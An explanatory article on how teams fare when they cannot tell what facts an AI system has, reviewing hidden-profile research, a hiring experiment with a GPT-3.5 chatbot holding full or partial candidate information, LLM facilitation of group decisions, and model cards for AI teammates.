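# When teams cannot tell what an AI system knows

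## What it means not to know what an AI system knows

Opaque AI knowledge means that people use an AI system to help them decide but cannot tell which relevant facts it has. A doctor who reads a model's estimate that a patient has a disease may not know whether the model had the latest blood test. A worker on a child abuse hotline may see a risk score without knowing whether anything the caller just said went into it. Here, an AI system "knows" a fact if the fact was available to it and could change its output, whether or not the system understands or believes anything.

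These users cannot see the knowledge configuration, which *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) defines as the amount and structure of the decision-relevant information that the people and the AI have between them. Structure matters as much as amount, because ten relevant facts from an AI can reverse a decision if nobody else has them but add very little if the whole team already does. Outside the laboratory, a team rarely gets a list of which facts it shares with the AI and which only the AI has, so it has to infer the configuration from the AI's answers. Zercher and colleagues built this difficulty into a hiring experiment with a chatbot.

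### Where the facts come from

An AI system's facts come from several layers, and a user may be able to see one of them and none of the rest.

Training data is the text or records a model learned from. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Someone who asks about a regulation that changed after that date will tend to get the old rule, written as fluently as any other answer, unless another layer of the system supplies the new one. Coverage is also thin for the last months before the cutoff, because people go on writing about any given month for years.

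A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs for each case. A doctor may know that a model learned from a million patient records without knowing whether it has this patient's age. Unobservables are factors that affect the outcome but are not available to the model. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that uses EEG signals, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, to predict whether a comatose patient will recover after cardiac arrest. The physician may also have other test results. Those results are the physician's private information, meaning relevant facts that a person has and the AI lacks. Some unobservables are not private information, because no one involved has them.

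Many assistants search a collection of documents, or the web, before they answer, and add the passages they find to the text that the model works from. The answer depends on which collection the search covered, how recent its copy was and which passages ranked highest, so a memo that the search missed has no effect on it.

An AI system can also draw on its prompt, which is the instructions and files sent to the model along with a request. Users supply much of this themselves. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly use generative AI at work. Interviewees described sending whole PDFs and pasting in code, and one with a background in psychology pasted in notes from diagnostic conversations. But the company that deploys an assistant can add instructions that users never see, and on a team, one person may have uploaded a file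 that the others don't know about.

Stored memory is what a system keeps from earlier sessions. Interviewees told Meske and colleagues that the assistant lost whatever it had learned about them as soon as they opened a new chat. By contrast, *Hivemind* (2026) describes memory systems that record people's decisions, and the context behind them, as they work, without anyone choosing what to keep. It also proposes that agents acting for different people should exchange such records. Whether a new session starts without memory of earlier ones therefore depends on the product. Workplace assistants can draw on most of these layers at once, so a cutoff date alone is little help in judging how current an answer is.

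### Knowledge, reasoning and accuracy

Opaque knowledge often occurs together with opaque reasoning and unknown accuracy, and people tend to complain about all three as the "black box". The coma case shows how they differ. A physician who cannot tell whether the model had the patient's brain scan as well as the EEG is dealing with opaque knowledge. If the vendor tells her that the model reads only the EEG, she knows what went in, but the reasoning is still opaque because she cannot follow the steps by which a neural network with millions of parameters turns the signal into "20% chance of recovery". If the network were replaced with a checklist that adds one point for each of five findings, she could see every input and do the sum herself. But the checklist's accuracy would be unknown if nobody had compared its scores with what later happened to patients.

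Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A validation study might show that a model is right nine times in ten, but the physician would still not know whether its advice adds anything to the tests she has already read.

There is some experimental evidence that people need more than an account of the model's reasoning. SHAP, a common explanation technique, shows how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to highlight information that people's own decisions had not already captured. In a crowdsourced experiment, participants who saw the adapted version next to the ordinary one reduced their error, relative to people deciding alone, by more than participants who saw only the ordinary one or no explanation. Both groups that saw the ordinary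 version could see the model's reasoning equally well, so the extra gain plausibly came from seeing where the model could add to what they already had. The experiment does not fully separate this effect from that of explaining the model's reasoning, since the adapted version also explains how inputs bear on a prediction.

### Metaknowledge and transactive memory

Metaknowledge is knowing what you, your colleagues or AI systems know and do not know. It can help even when you lack the knowledge itself. A nurse who has forgotten a dose can still get it right if they know that the ward pharmacist can tell them.

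In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues described transactive memory, a group's shared sense of who knows what. Members learn what the others know, keep that knowledge up to date and ask the right person when they need information, so nobody has to remember everything. Researchers look for it in how members recognise each other's specialities, trust each other's contributions and divide the work accordingly.

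Interviews by Meske and colleagues suggest that people had a good working sense of which tasks AI tools suited, such as editing text or fixing code, but were much less sure which facts a tool had. One complained that the AI always acts as if it knew everything. They trusted output most when the tool reworked content they had vetted and supplied, and checked it hardest when it brought in facts from elsewhere. This seems sensible for people who can see the prompt but none of the other layers. The evidence comes from 14 regular users describing their own habits, so it shows how they picture the tools but not whether that picture was accurate.

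A call screener who does not know what information a risk model has also cannot tell which of her observations are hers alone. Holstein and colleagues report that screeners told interviewers they were unsure what the model had access to and wanted the interface to help. Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, point to research on how people project their own knowledge onto others and so assume that a private fact is already shared. A screener who does the same with a risk model will assume that it has already accounted for the caller's tone of voice.

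### Complementary and redundant knowledge

AI information is complementary when it adds to what the team has and redundant when it repeats it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, make this exact. Let v(S) be the largest cut in expected loss that a decision-maker could get from a signal S by using it perfectly. With H for the person's information and A for the AI's, the value of the AI to that person is

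v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

that is, the value of having both minus the value of what the person had anyway. If A mostly repeats H, this is close to zero however good A is by itself. It can also be far larger than v(A). Take a rare disease that doctors treat only above some level of confidence. The bedside signs alone may not reach that level, nor the AI's patterns from past records, while the two together do. The AI would then be nearly worthless alone and very valuable next to the doctor.

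Guo and colleagues compute a similar difference from people's actual decisions. They caution that a small value can mean either that the signal is unrelated to the outcome or that people had already used it or something equivalent.

The same question applies to what people know that a model does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a test of whether experts' judgments carry information about the outcome beyond what the model's inputs provide. In data from a hospital emergency department, physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding appeared to draw on information that a standard screening algorithm did not have. The test can detect such information, but it does not identify what the physicians noticed.

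A small calculation shows how much overlap can change the value of advice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, so the odds are 1 to 1. A test result then raises the probability to 70%, which gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. The doctor consults an AI system, and its output is also 70%.

If the AI used independent evidence, say a scan that the doctor has not seen, that evidence multiplies the odds by 2.33 again:

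2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, and 5.44 / (1 + 5.44) ≈ 84%.

"Independent" here means that, among sick patients and likewise among healthy ones, the test result does not help predict the scan result. If the AI read the same test instead, its advice adds no information and the chance stays at 70%. A doctor who treats above 80% should therefore treat if the AI read an independent scan and hold off if it read the same test. The same advice deserves different weight in each case, and she cannot tell from the screen which case applies.

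She could average over the two cases. Suppose she thinks them equally likely, and that the test and the scan each give the right answer 70% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike. Two readings of one test always agree, while the test and the scan agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so agreement is some evidence that the AI read her test. Both readings come out positive with probability (0.49 + 0.70)/2 = 0.595 if the patient is sick and (0.09 + 0.30)/2 = 0.195 if not, which gives a 75% chance of disease. This is the best estimate she can make without knowing which one the AI read, but it is too low if the AI had the scan and too high if it had her test.

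Experiments have found that people tend to treat overlapping sources as if they were independent instead of averaging them, a habit economists call correlation neglect. In this example, it would take the doctor to 84% every time. Amin and colleagues analyse how AI advice affects someone who always makes this mistake. When overlap is low, the person still gains from the advice. When overlap is intermediate, a weak AI leaves the person worse off than no AI, because counting shared evidence twice does more harm than the new evidence does good, and only a considerably stronger AI makes up for it. When overlap is high, either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the person with AI advice. These results assume a simplified decision-maker who never notices overlap, whereas a doctor who knew what the AI had read could discount the shared evidence. Waiting for better models may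 not help much, because if an AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, the share of its information that repeats the person's stays roughly constant as the AI improves.

Repetition misleads AI systems too. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, gave language models several reports that all repeated one wrong cue. An 8-billion-parameter model with a procedure that checked each report against the record behind it beat a 70-billion-parameter model without one by 68 percentage points.

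### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have studied this problem in all-human groups since the 1980s with the hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each holds alone. In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students in groups of four chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. Some groups read complete descriptions. In the rest, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each member, so the group together still had all the information. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% (seven) of the 38 groups with divided facts. In all seven, at least two members had favoured A before the discussion began.

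Stasser and Titus's main explanation is that groups discuss shared information, the facts that every member has, more than unshared information, the facts that only one member has. Chance accounts for part of this. If each of four people has a 30% chance of bringing up any fact they have read, a fact that all four have read comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact that only one has read comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already like, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one. Han cites a review of 65 studies in which groups talked substantially more about shared facts and were far less likely to find the best option than groups with complete information. In three-person groups, Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of the decision.

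Some of this is probably a failure of metaknowledge. The 1985 experimenters warned every student that the sheets might be incomplete and that others might have different facts, but did not say who had which facts. Most groups with divided facts still failed, although without an unwarned group for comparison, we cannot tell whether the warning helped a little. A group's beliefs about its total stock of facts seem to make a difference. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), 67% of groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify a guilty suspect found the right one, compared with 35% of groups that believed they did not.

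But better metaknowledge would not solve every problem. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt first gave each person some of the facts, then a written discussion that included all of them. People still hardly ever solved the task. A lack of motivation doesn't fully explain such failures either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups mostly chose an inferior option even when the experimenters aligned the members' preferences and paid them for good choices.

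An AI system that joins such a group is like a member whose sheet nobody else has read. People also treat a fact as more reliable when someone else in the group can confirm it, a habit psychologists call social validation. Nobody else can confirm a fact that only the AI has, and before they ran their experiment, Zercher and colleagues suspected that people might take such a fact for an error.

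## A hiring committee and a chatbot with undisclosed information

Zercher and colleagues gave mock hiring committees a chatbot without telling them how much information it had. They recruited German-speaking students and excluded eight because of faults in the chatbot, leaving 215 participants in 81 teams. Each team acted as the selection committee of a fictitious airline and chose a long-distance pilot from four candidates called Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta. Each participant earned €12, plus €3 if their team chose the right candidate.

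### The task

The candidates had ten attributes each, 40 in all. Gamma was the right choice, with seven good attributes (such as staying calm under stress) and three bad ones. Each of the others had four good attributes and six bad ones. The researchers had checked in a pretest that the good attributes were about equally good and the bad ones about equally bad, so counting them was a fair way to rank the candidates.

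The researchers then divided the facts among three information sheets. Every sheet had the same 16 shared facts: all the good points of Alpha, Beta and Delta, Gamma's three bad points, and one of Gamma's good points. The other 24 facts were unshared, and each sheet had eight of them, two about each candidate. This gives the following counts of good and bad points.

| Facts available | Gamma | Alpha, Beta or Delta |
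|---|---|---|
| One sheet | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| Any two sheets together | 5 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| All three sheets | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Someone with only one sheet should prefer any other candidate to Gamma, but two people who combine their sheets completely should already prefer Gamma. This affects how the results should be interpreted.

Participants had ten minutes to memorise a sheet, then wrote down what they could recall and named a favourite. The experimenters told them that some of their facts were shared, that each person also had facts nobody else had, and that one candidate was best. Teams talked face to face for up to 30 minutes.

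Twenty-five teams of three had no AI. Another 28 teams of three had a fully informed chatbot, with all 40 facts (the paper calls this "centralized" knowledge). The last 28 teams had two people and a partly informed chatbot, which had the third sheet ("asymmetric" knowledge). That chatbot therefore had 24 facts, including eight that neither person had read.

The chatbot, named Alex, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered typed questions on a laptop, but could not hear the discussion. A prompt that users never saw contained its facts and an instruction to compare good points with bad ones, giving each point the same weight. As a result, the fully informed version recommended Gamma and the partly informed version recommended one of the other three. Participants learned that Alex had information relevant to the decision, but not how much it had or how much of it overlapped with theirs.

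### The information asymmetries model

The predictions came from a theory of all-human groups, the information asymmetries model, which Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) set out in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*. According to the model, if each member's own facts already point to the best option, a vote will select it, so discussion can teach people things but cannot improve the choice. In a hidden profile, a group can choose better by discussion than by vote if it handles shared and unshared facts evenly. The model describes several ways groups fail to do this.

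One is negotiation focus, in which members trade preferences instead of facts and settle on the most popular option. Brodbeck and colleagues cite a study of juries in which about a third voted early and repeatedly, while another third reviewed the evidence first. Negotiating is harmless when members' initial preferences are sound, but in a hidden profile most aren't, so the group quickly agrees on the wrong option.

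Shared information bias is the tendency described by Stasser and Titus. In the model, it also includes groups' tendency to repeat a shared fact, once someone has mentioned it, more than they would an unshared one. As a discussion continues, fewer shared facts remain unmentioned, so unshared ones become more likely to come up. Negotiation focus makes this bias worse because a group that agrees early stops talking before it reaches that point.

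Social validation affects each person's own judgment. If one member reports a shared fact, such as that Beta keeps a cool head in a crisis, another can say "I have that too". Nobody can back up an unshared fact this way, so people may give it little weight even after hearing it. The model also includes people's preference both for facts they brought themselves and for facts that favour the option they already like. For these reasons, a group can discuss every fact and still choose badly. Brodbeck and colleagues report that groups without special help mostly solve between 0% and 30% of hidden profiles.

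Zercher and colleagues expected a chatbot to reduce the first two problems, and a fully informed chatbot to reduce them more than a partly informed one. The fully informed chatbot would recommend a candidate whom few members wanted, which should make them stop counting votes and compare facts. It would also show them every unshared fact. The partly informed chatbot would add only its own unshared facts, and it might recommend the wrong candidate whom a member already favoured. The researchers had registered the study in advance but turned some of its research questions into hypotheses only while revising the paper.

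Zercher and colleagues also extended the model to cover how people treat the AI. "AI collaboration focus" is what a team uses the chatbot for, such as collecting facts, asking for advice or challenging its answers, and how intensively. "AI information processing" is how the team uses the chatbot's facts in its discussion and decision. The last addition is trust in the AI, which they trace to social validation. When the chatbot is fully informed, every fact it produces is one that at least one person has read and can confirm. When it is partly informed, nobody can confirm its eight unique facts. The researchers made no firm predictions about these additions and developed their categories of AI use by watching the videos.

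### What the teams chose and discussed

The main results, from Zercher and colleagues, were:

| | No AI | Fully informed chatbot | Partly informed chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per team | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% (7 of 25) | 68% (19 of 28) | 29% (8 of 28) |
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Decisions that matched the chatbot's advice | – | 79% | 41% |
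| Trust in the chatbot, out of 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

Only the teams with the fully informed chatbot clearly did better than random guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time. They outperformed teams without AI by 40 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 15 to 65. The partly informed chatbot made a difference of less than one point, with an interval of about −24 to +25, but the study had too few teams to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

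Teams with the partly informed chatbot mentioned more of both the shared and the unshared facts than teams without AI, so the balance between the two hardly changed. On a measure where 50% means no bias towards mentioning shared facts, these teams scored 60%, the same as teams without AI. Teams with the fully informed chatbot scored 51%.

Participants' initial preferences strongly influenced the team's decision unless the chatbot was fully informed. Before the discussion, 23% of participants favoured Gamma, because the researchers had deliberately made the hidden profile weak enough for preferences to vary. Six of the seven successful teams without AI included someone who already favoured Gamma, as did all eight successful teams with the partly informed chatbot. The paper's chi-square statistics imply that 11 teams in each of these conditions had such a member, so among teams with no such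 member, only 1 of 14 without AI and none of 17 with the partly informed chatbot chose Gamma. With the fully informed chatbot, success was not reliably related to whether anyone had favoured Gamma beforehand.

Teams with the partly informed chatbot asked it for advice and questioned its answers more often than teams with the fully informed one. They also sent it more messages, about 11 on average against 8, though this difference was not statistically significant. They discussed the unshared facts on the chatbot's sheet more than those on either person's sheet. The average intensity of discussion was 1.01 for the chatbot's facts, against 0.58 and 0.36 for the two people's, although only the larger gap was significant in the study's main test. This attention to the chatbot did not improve the teams' accuracy.

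According to the chat logs, 22 of the 28 teams in each AI condition got the chatbot to give them its complete list of facts. With the fully informed chatbot, 18 of those 22 teams chose Gamma, compared with only 1 of the 6 that never got the list. With the partly informed chatbot, 5 of the 22 teams that got the list chose Gamma, as did 3 of the 6 that didn't. Teams decided for themselves whether to ask, so the more diligent ones may have both asked and chosen well. Still, teams seem to have needed to see the facts behind the recommendation of Gamma before they would act on it.

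### The chatbot's advice and its facts

According to the paper, people distrusted the partly informed chatbot, rejected its suggestions and so failed to benefit from what it knew. But its suggestions were wrong, and any team that followed them lost the bonus, so the low acceptance rate is not a sign of poor judgment. Acceptance also doesn't measure influence very well, because the researchers counted advice as accepted whenever the team's decision matched it. A pair that had wanted Beta all along would count as accepting advice to hire Beta.

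Teams that rejected the chatbot's advice did not always find Gamma, either. Of the 22 teams in the acceptance count, nine chose the chatbot's candidate and 13 chose someone else. Only eight teams in the whole condition chose Gamma, so at least five of those 13 must have rejected one wrong candidate and chosen another.

The loss came from not using the eight facts that only the chatbot had. These were two more good points for Gamma and two more bad points for each rival. Adding them takes Gamma from 5 good and 3 bad points to 7 good and 3 bad, and each rival from 4 good and 4 bad to 4 good and 6 bad, so Gamma wins much more clearly. A team could have rejected the recommendation and still used the facts behind it.

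But the pair did not strictly need those facts. Their two sheets, fully combined, already favour Gamma, although Zercher and colleagues describe the facts as necessary to complete the task properly. So the pair failed at least partly because they did not pool their own information, which they could have done without trusting the chatbot.

Forgetting probably contributed. On the recall test, participants remembered about 10 of the 24 facts on their sheet, so even a pair that shared everything it remembered had an incomplete count. For these teams, the fully informed chatbot also served as a written record of what they had read and forgotten.

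This complicates the distinction between complementary and redundant knowledge. Between them, the three people had read every fact the fully informed chatbot had. By the formula of Amin and colleagues, the chatbot would have had no value for a team that remembered and shared everything. For real teams, it came with a gain of 40 points. Redundant information can evidently be very valuable when people forget or never mention what they have read, which is a reason to measure an AI's contribution against what people actually use, as Guo and colleagues do.

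It also leaves open how much of the gain required a chatbot. In the 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, 83% of groups whose members had all read complete descriptions chose the best candidate. Here, 82% of the teams that got the full list from the fully informed chatbot did so. The tasks differ and the match may be a coincidence, but a printout of the 40 facts might have produced much of the same gain. The chatbot's hidden prompt also contained the scoring rule, and teams often asked it how much a particular attribute mattered in a pilot, so some of its advantage may have come from that rule.

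In the videos, one person usually sat at the laptop and read the chatbot's facts aloud to the rest. This may be a mundane reason why teams discussed the partly informed chatbot's facts so much. Reading a fact aloud counts as mentioning it, so a high score can mean that people recited a fact without weighing it.

### Pairs compared with trios

The researchers used pairs, with the chatbot in place of the third person, so that the total number of facts would be the same in every condition. This was reasonable, but it meant that the partly informed teams differed from the others in two ways. The study did not include pairs with two sheets and no chatbot. If such pairs would have chosen Gamma 15% of the time, the partly informed chatbot nearly doubled their accuracy, but if they would have chosen it 40% of the time, the chatbot lowered it.

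Team size could matter a lot on this task. The researchers adapted it from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), which tested 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did better even when every member was wrong, and better still when someone already backed the right candidate. Disagreement is less likely in a pair. If people's first choices were independent and followed the overall pattern in the pilot study, about 26% of pairs would start out agreeing, compared with 7% of trios.

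Those results also suggest that the fully informed chatbot not only supplied facts but also argued for Gamma, the right candidate, when often nobody else did. The pilot study cannot separate the effect of having all the facts from that of having an advocate.

Team size also affects the measures of how intensely teams talked. The paper reports overall discussion intensity of 0.52 for teams with the fully informed chatbot and 0.78 for teams with the partly informed one, after adjusting for the number of people. If that adjustment simply divided by the number of people, three and two respectively, it would account for the entire gap, since 0.52 × 3 and 0.78 × 2 both equal 1.56. The comparison between the chatbot's sheet and the two people's sheets does not have this problem, because it was made within the same teams.

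### How strong the case for social validation is

Zercher and colleagues infer social validation from two kinds of evidence. In the videos, people working with the partly informed chatbot often seemed more surprised by its unshared facts than by a human teammate's. They also trusted it less, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. No condition varied only whether someone could confirm a given fact.

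The trust scores have another possible explanation. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the decision, and one item asked whether Alex had been like a real expert in assessing the candidates. Someone who had just seen Alex recommend a candidate with obvious faults might well say no, no matter who could confirm its facts. So the distrust could have come from the bad advice, and need not be why participants neglected the facts.

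The evidence about social validation among people is better. Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) varied it directly in *Social validation in group decision making*. In their first experiment, 231 students chose between two job candidates and then read the script of a discussion in which they appeared as a speaker. The other speakers either confirmed a fact or said it was new to them. The favourite's lead shrank by about 10 points on a 100-point scale when another speaker confirmed new facts that went against the reader's choice, and grew by 2 points when nobody confirmed them. Confirming facts that supported the favourite made no reliable difference.

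In a second experiment, people read a script page by page, and most of the new facts went against their first choice. They changed their minds after 2.0 pages on average if the other speakers confirmed those facts and after 2.7 if they didn't. The researchers then found the same pattern in live discussions with two actors. Their explanation is that people accept welcome facts at face value and examine only unwelcome ones, so confirmation from someone else matters only for the unwelcome facts.

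This makes the explanation for the chatbot teams more plausible, but also narrower. For someone who wants to hire Beta, four of the chatbot's eight unique facts are unwelcome (two faults of Beta's and two strengths of Gamma's). The other four are faults of Alpha and Delta. A lack of confirmation should make only the unwelcome four less persuasive, and those are the ones that could change this person's mind. Someone who already favours Gamma should accept Gamma's extra strengths without confirmation. The pilot study fits this explanation, since all the successes with the partly informed chatbot came from teams with a Gamma supporter. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a supporter argues for their favourite and sometimes wins.

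It is less clear whether people validate a chatbot's facts in the same way as a colleague's. Participants saw Alex much more as a tool (4.2 out of 5) than as a team member (2.4), even though the experimenters had introduced it as part of the team. People might want a tool to show them a document, and not care much whether a colleague remembers the same thing. Brodbeck and colleagues note that people don't show their usual scepticism towards unshared facts that come with evidence, such as a chart in a boardroom. Zercher and colleagues similarly advise teams to check AI information against original sources, but participants in this experiment had none to check.

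*AI as a Team Member* (2026), the University of Mannheim's summary for businesses, makes claims that the data do not support. It reports as a finding that people trust AI information only if they can verify it against their own knowledge. But people who could not verify the partly informed chatbot's unique facts still rated their trust at 3.21 out of 5, above the midpoint. The summary also says the fully informed chatbot recommended the option that people most strongly rejected. The chatbot recommended Gamma, which was the first choice of 27% of people in those teams, just behind Beta at 29%. Alpha was the least popular.

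### A newer model without any facts

GPT-3.5 is an early chatbot model, but a stronger one would not have fixed the central problem, because anyone who counts the points on a single sheet gets 4–2 for the wrong candidates and 3–3 for Gamma. A better assistant could warn that its list may be incomplete, or ask people for their facts before recommending anyone. Pairs could have typed in everything they remembered and asked Alex for a new count, but they rarely gave it any facts.

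A later experiment suggests that an AI can help a group choose well without having facts of its own. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose among candidates for a faculty post in an online chat. In two of the three conditions, GPT-5 followed the conversation, summarised what people had written, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It had not been given the candidates' attributes or told who was best. All three members voted for the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the facilitator and 56.5% of groups with it. The rate was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

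When the facilitator wrote to the whole group, members disclosed an average of 2.3 of the six unshared facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 without it. The private version produced no reliable increase in disclosure, so disclosure cannot fully explain why groups did better. Part of the improvement may have come from greater agreement. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and both versions made unanimity much more likely, so the facilitator may sometimes have persuaded the last dissenter in a group that had already found the answer.

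The two experiments are hard to compare. Córdova and colleagues told participants the scoring rule, and their groups typed instead of talking, so the model received everything that people shared. Even so, their result weakens the idea that an AI must have all the information to help a team. The partly informed chatbot in the pilot study may have failed partly because it recommended someone before it had received the pair's information. A fair test would give the chatbot the same sheet but have it supply only facts, not a recommendation.

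### What disclosure might have changed

The experimenters did not tell any team in the pilot study what information its chatbot had. They compared a chatbot that had more information with one that had less, so the experiment cannot show that disclosure would have helped. Both the paper and the university's summary nevertheless recommend that organisations make AI knowledge more transparent. Testing whether disclosure helps would take at least two more conditions, one for each chatbot, in which the experimenters told the team what information the chatbot had.

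There is a good argument that telling teams what the AI has read would help. Suppose the experimenters had told a pair, "Alex has read one sheet, like each of you, and some of its facts are new to you both." The pair could then have worked out that Alex's recommendation deserved no more weight than either person's first impression, but that its list was worth adding to their own. Brodbeck and colleagues make the related argument that, in human groups, knowing who is an expert in what gives people grounds to accept a fact that nobody else can confirm.

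The chat logs give some reason for doubt. The 22 pairs that got the partly informed chatbot's full list could see which facts it had offered, six for each candidate, the same number as on their own sheets. They could not know whether it had more or how reliable its source was. Only five of these pairs chose Gamma. An explicit statement might have settled those doubts, or it might have led people to dismiss the chatbot as no better informed than they were. Experiments that tell people what a teammate knows are a better guide to which is more likely.

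## Teams that are told what a member or an AI can contribute

Psychologists studied the effect of telling groups who knew what long before teams included AI systems. In an experiment reported in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, 1995), people read a murder mystery and then met in groups of three to name the culprit. Each group had all the clues between its members, but each member's version of the story lacked some of the critical ones. Members also had extra information about particular suspects. In some groups, the experimenters told everyone which member had extra information about which suspect. Those groups mentioned more of the unshared clues and were more likely to name the right suspect.

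Warning individual members that they would get more information about a specific suspect did not help. A warned member has some metaknowledge, because she can guess which of her clues the others lack, but the others don't know to ask her for them. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum concluded that groups pool unshared facts well when members recognise each other's responsibility for particular topics. That recognition might lead the others to ask for her clues, or it might make them more willing to believe a clue that only she has read. Only the second effect would address the problem of social validation, and the results do not distinguish between the two.

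Stasser, Vaughan and Stewart (2000), in *Pooling Unshared Information*, again reported benefits when members knew who had access to which information.

### Who has to know, and how much

Reminding team members that they have different facts seems to help less than telling them who has which facts. Stasser and Titus gave their groups such a reminder in 1985, and most groups with divided facts still failed. In a randomised comparison reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had groups of five choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Before the discussion, 71 of the groups saw a message saying that people might have different information and should share everything relevant. These groups mentioned about 1.3 more of the 30 facts than the 70 groups that got no help, and 21% of them chose the right city, compared with 31% of the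 groups without help. Neither difference was statistically significant.

How many people know who the expert is also seems to matter. In an experiment summarized by its researchers in Social Science Space (2013), groups made a decision about a fictional company. One member of each group had more information than the rest, and the researchers varied how many members knew who that was. Groups in which a majority knew discussed unique information much more thoroughly than groups in which half or fewer knew. If the same holds for AI systems, a data sheet that only the person at the keyboard has read may do little for the team. In the hiring experiment with the chatbot, usually only one person was at the keyboard.

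Naming experts can also backfire when team members are competing. In *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making*, Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues gave three-person groups a hidden-profile task and told members either to cooperate or to compete. They expected expert roles to help cooperating groups and harm competing ones, and found that experts with competitive goals held information back. People who work with a chatbot may have careers to protect, and telling them what the chatbot lacks also shows them which of their own facts are worth withholding.

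The extra information in the murder mystery was also sorted by suspect, so a group could follow an instruction such as "Ask her about the gardener." The partly informed chatbot in the hiring experiment had two unshared facts about each of the four candidates, so it could not have been labeled the expert on any one of them. The experimenters could have told people that it had a few new facts about every candidate, but this is closer to the general reminder than to an expert role. Disclosure may therefore work better for an AI system with a distinct domain, such as one that reads only scans, than for one whose facts are spread across the same topics as everyone else's.

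### Reading about an AI teammate or practising with it

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested disclosure with an AI system instead of a human expert. The 60 participants, nearly all experienced video game players, each flew one aircraft in a surveillance game while a rule-based AI flew another. The team had four minutes per round to find out which targets on a map were hostile and what weapons the hostile ones had. An aircraft could identify a target safely but had to fly within a weapon's range to identify the weapon. The AI's aircraft could take more damage than the human's, so it was the better choice for identifying weapons.

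Twenty participants read a six-page model card, a document developers write to describe a machine learning model. It covered how the AI planned its path, its strengths and weaknesses, its decision rules, and technical details such as what it could observe. Another 20 flew a practice round with the AI, and the last 20 learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds and took a three-question quiz about what the AI would do in given situations.

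| | Read the card | Practised with the AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Average game score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of game scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Each quiz question asked which of two things the AI would do, so someone who guessed every answer would average about 1.5, the score of the group that got neither form of help. With 20 people per group, the experiment could not rule out a difference of about 100 points in game scores in either direction.

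The card and the practice did change how people used the AI. Both groups ordered it to identify weapons more often than the third group did, and the gap was widest in the first two rounds. After that, the third group began to work out the same strategy by watching. So the card mostly saved people the time of discovering the AI's strengths themselves. That could help a lot when a team decides only once, as a hiring committee does, and has no later rounds in which to catch up.

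Even with correct information, eight of the 20 people who read the card said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply it. This is probably partly because they did their training round without the AI and first flew with it when the scores already counted, whereas the practice group had flown with it before scoring began. Card readers who knew that the AI's aircraft was sturdier also still had to decide when and where to send it while steering their own.

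Parts of the card were hard to use. Most participants found the two formulas that set the AI's priorities too complex to help during play. One formula made the AI favour a quarter of the map only if it had at least seven more targets than the next densest quarter. When the quiz asked what the AI would do about a quarter with six more targets, 45% of the card readers answered correctly, about the same as the practice group (47%). In the third group, 30% answered correctly.

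The card also seems to have made people too cautious. Its readers tended to hand all the dangerous work to the AI, which reliably earned about 1,300 points (600 for identifying every target and 700 for keeping their own aircraft undamaged). But the AI could not identify all the weapons in time alone, so these players gave up a bonus of as much as 1,260 points for finishing early. Their caution explains why their scores varied less than those of the other players. Trying to finish early often did not raise a player's score, though the top players earned both that bonus and the points for undamaged aircraft. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with practice, which seems sensible, although they did not test the combination.

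Prior beliefs also hindered understanding. Among people who had read the card or practised, those with a background in AI or machine learning scored lower on the quiz than those without (1.45 against 2.11). Bowers and colleagues suspect that this group assumed the AI worked like others they knew. People without that background also had misconceptions, such as that every machine learning system keeps learning while in use.

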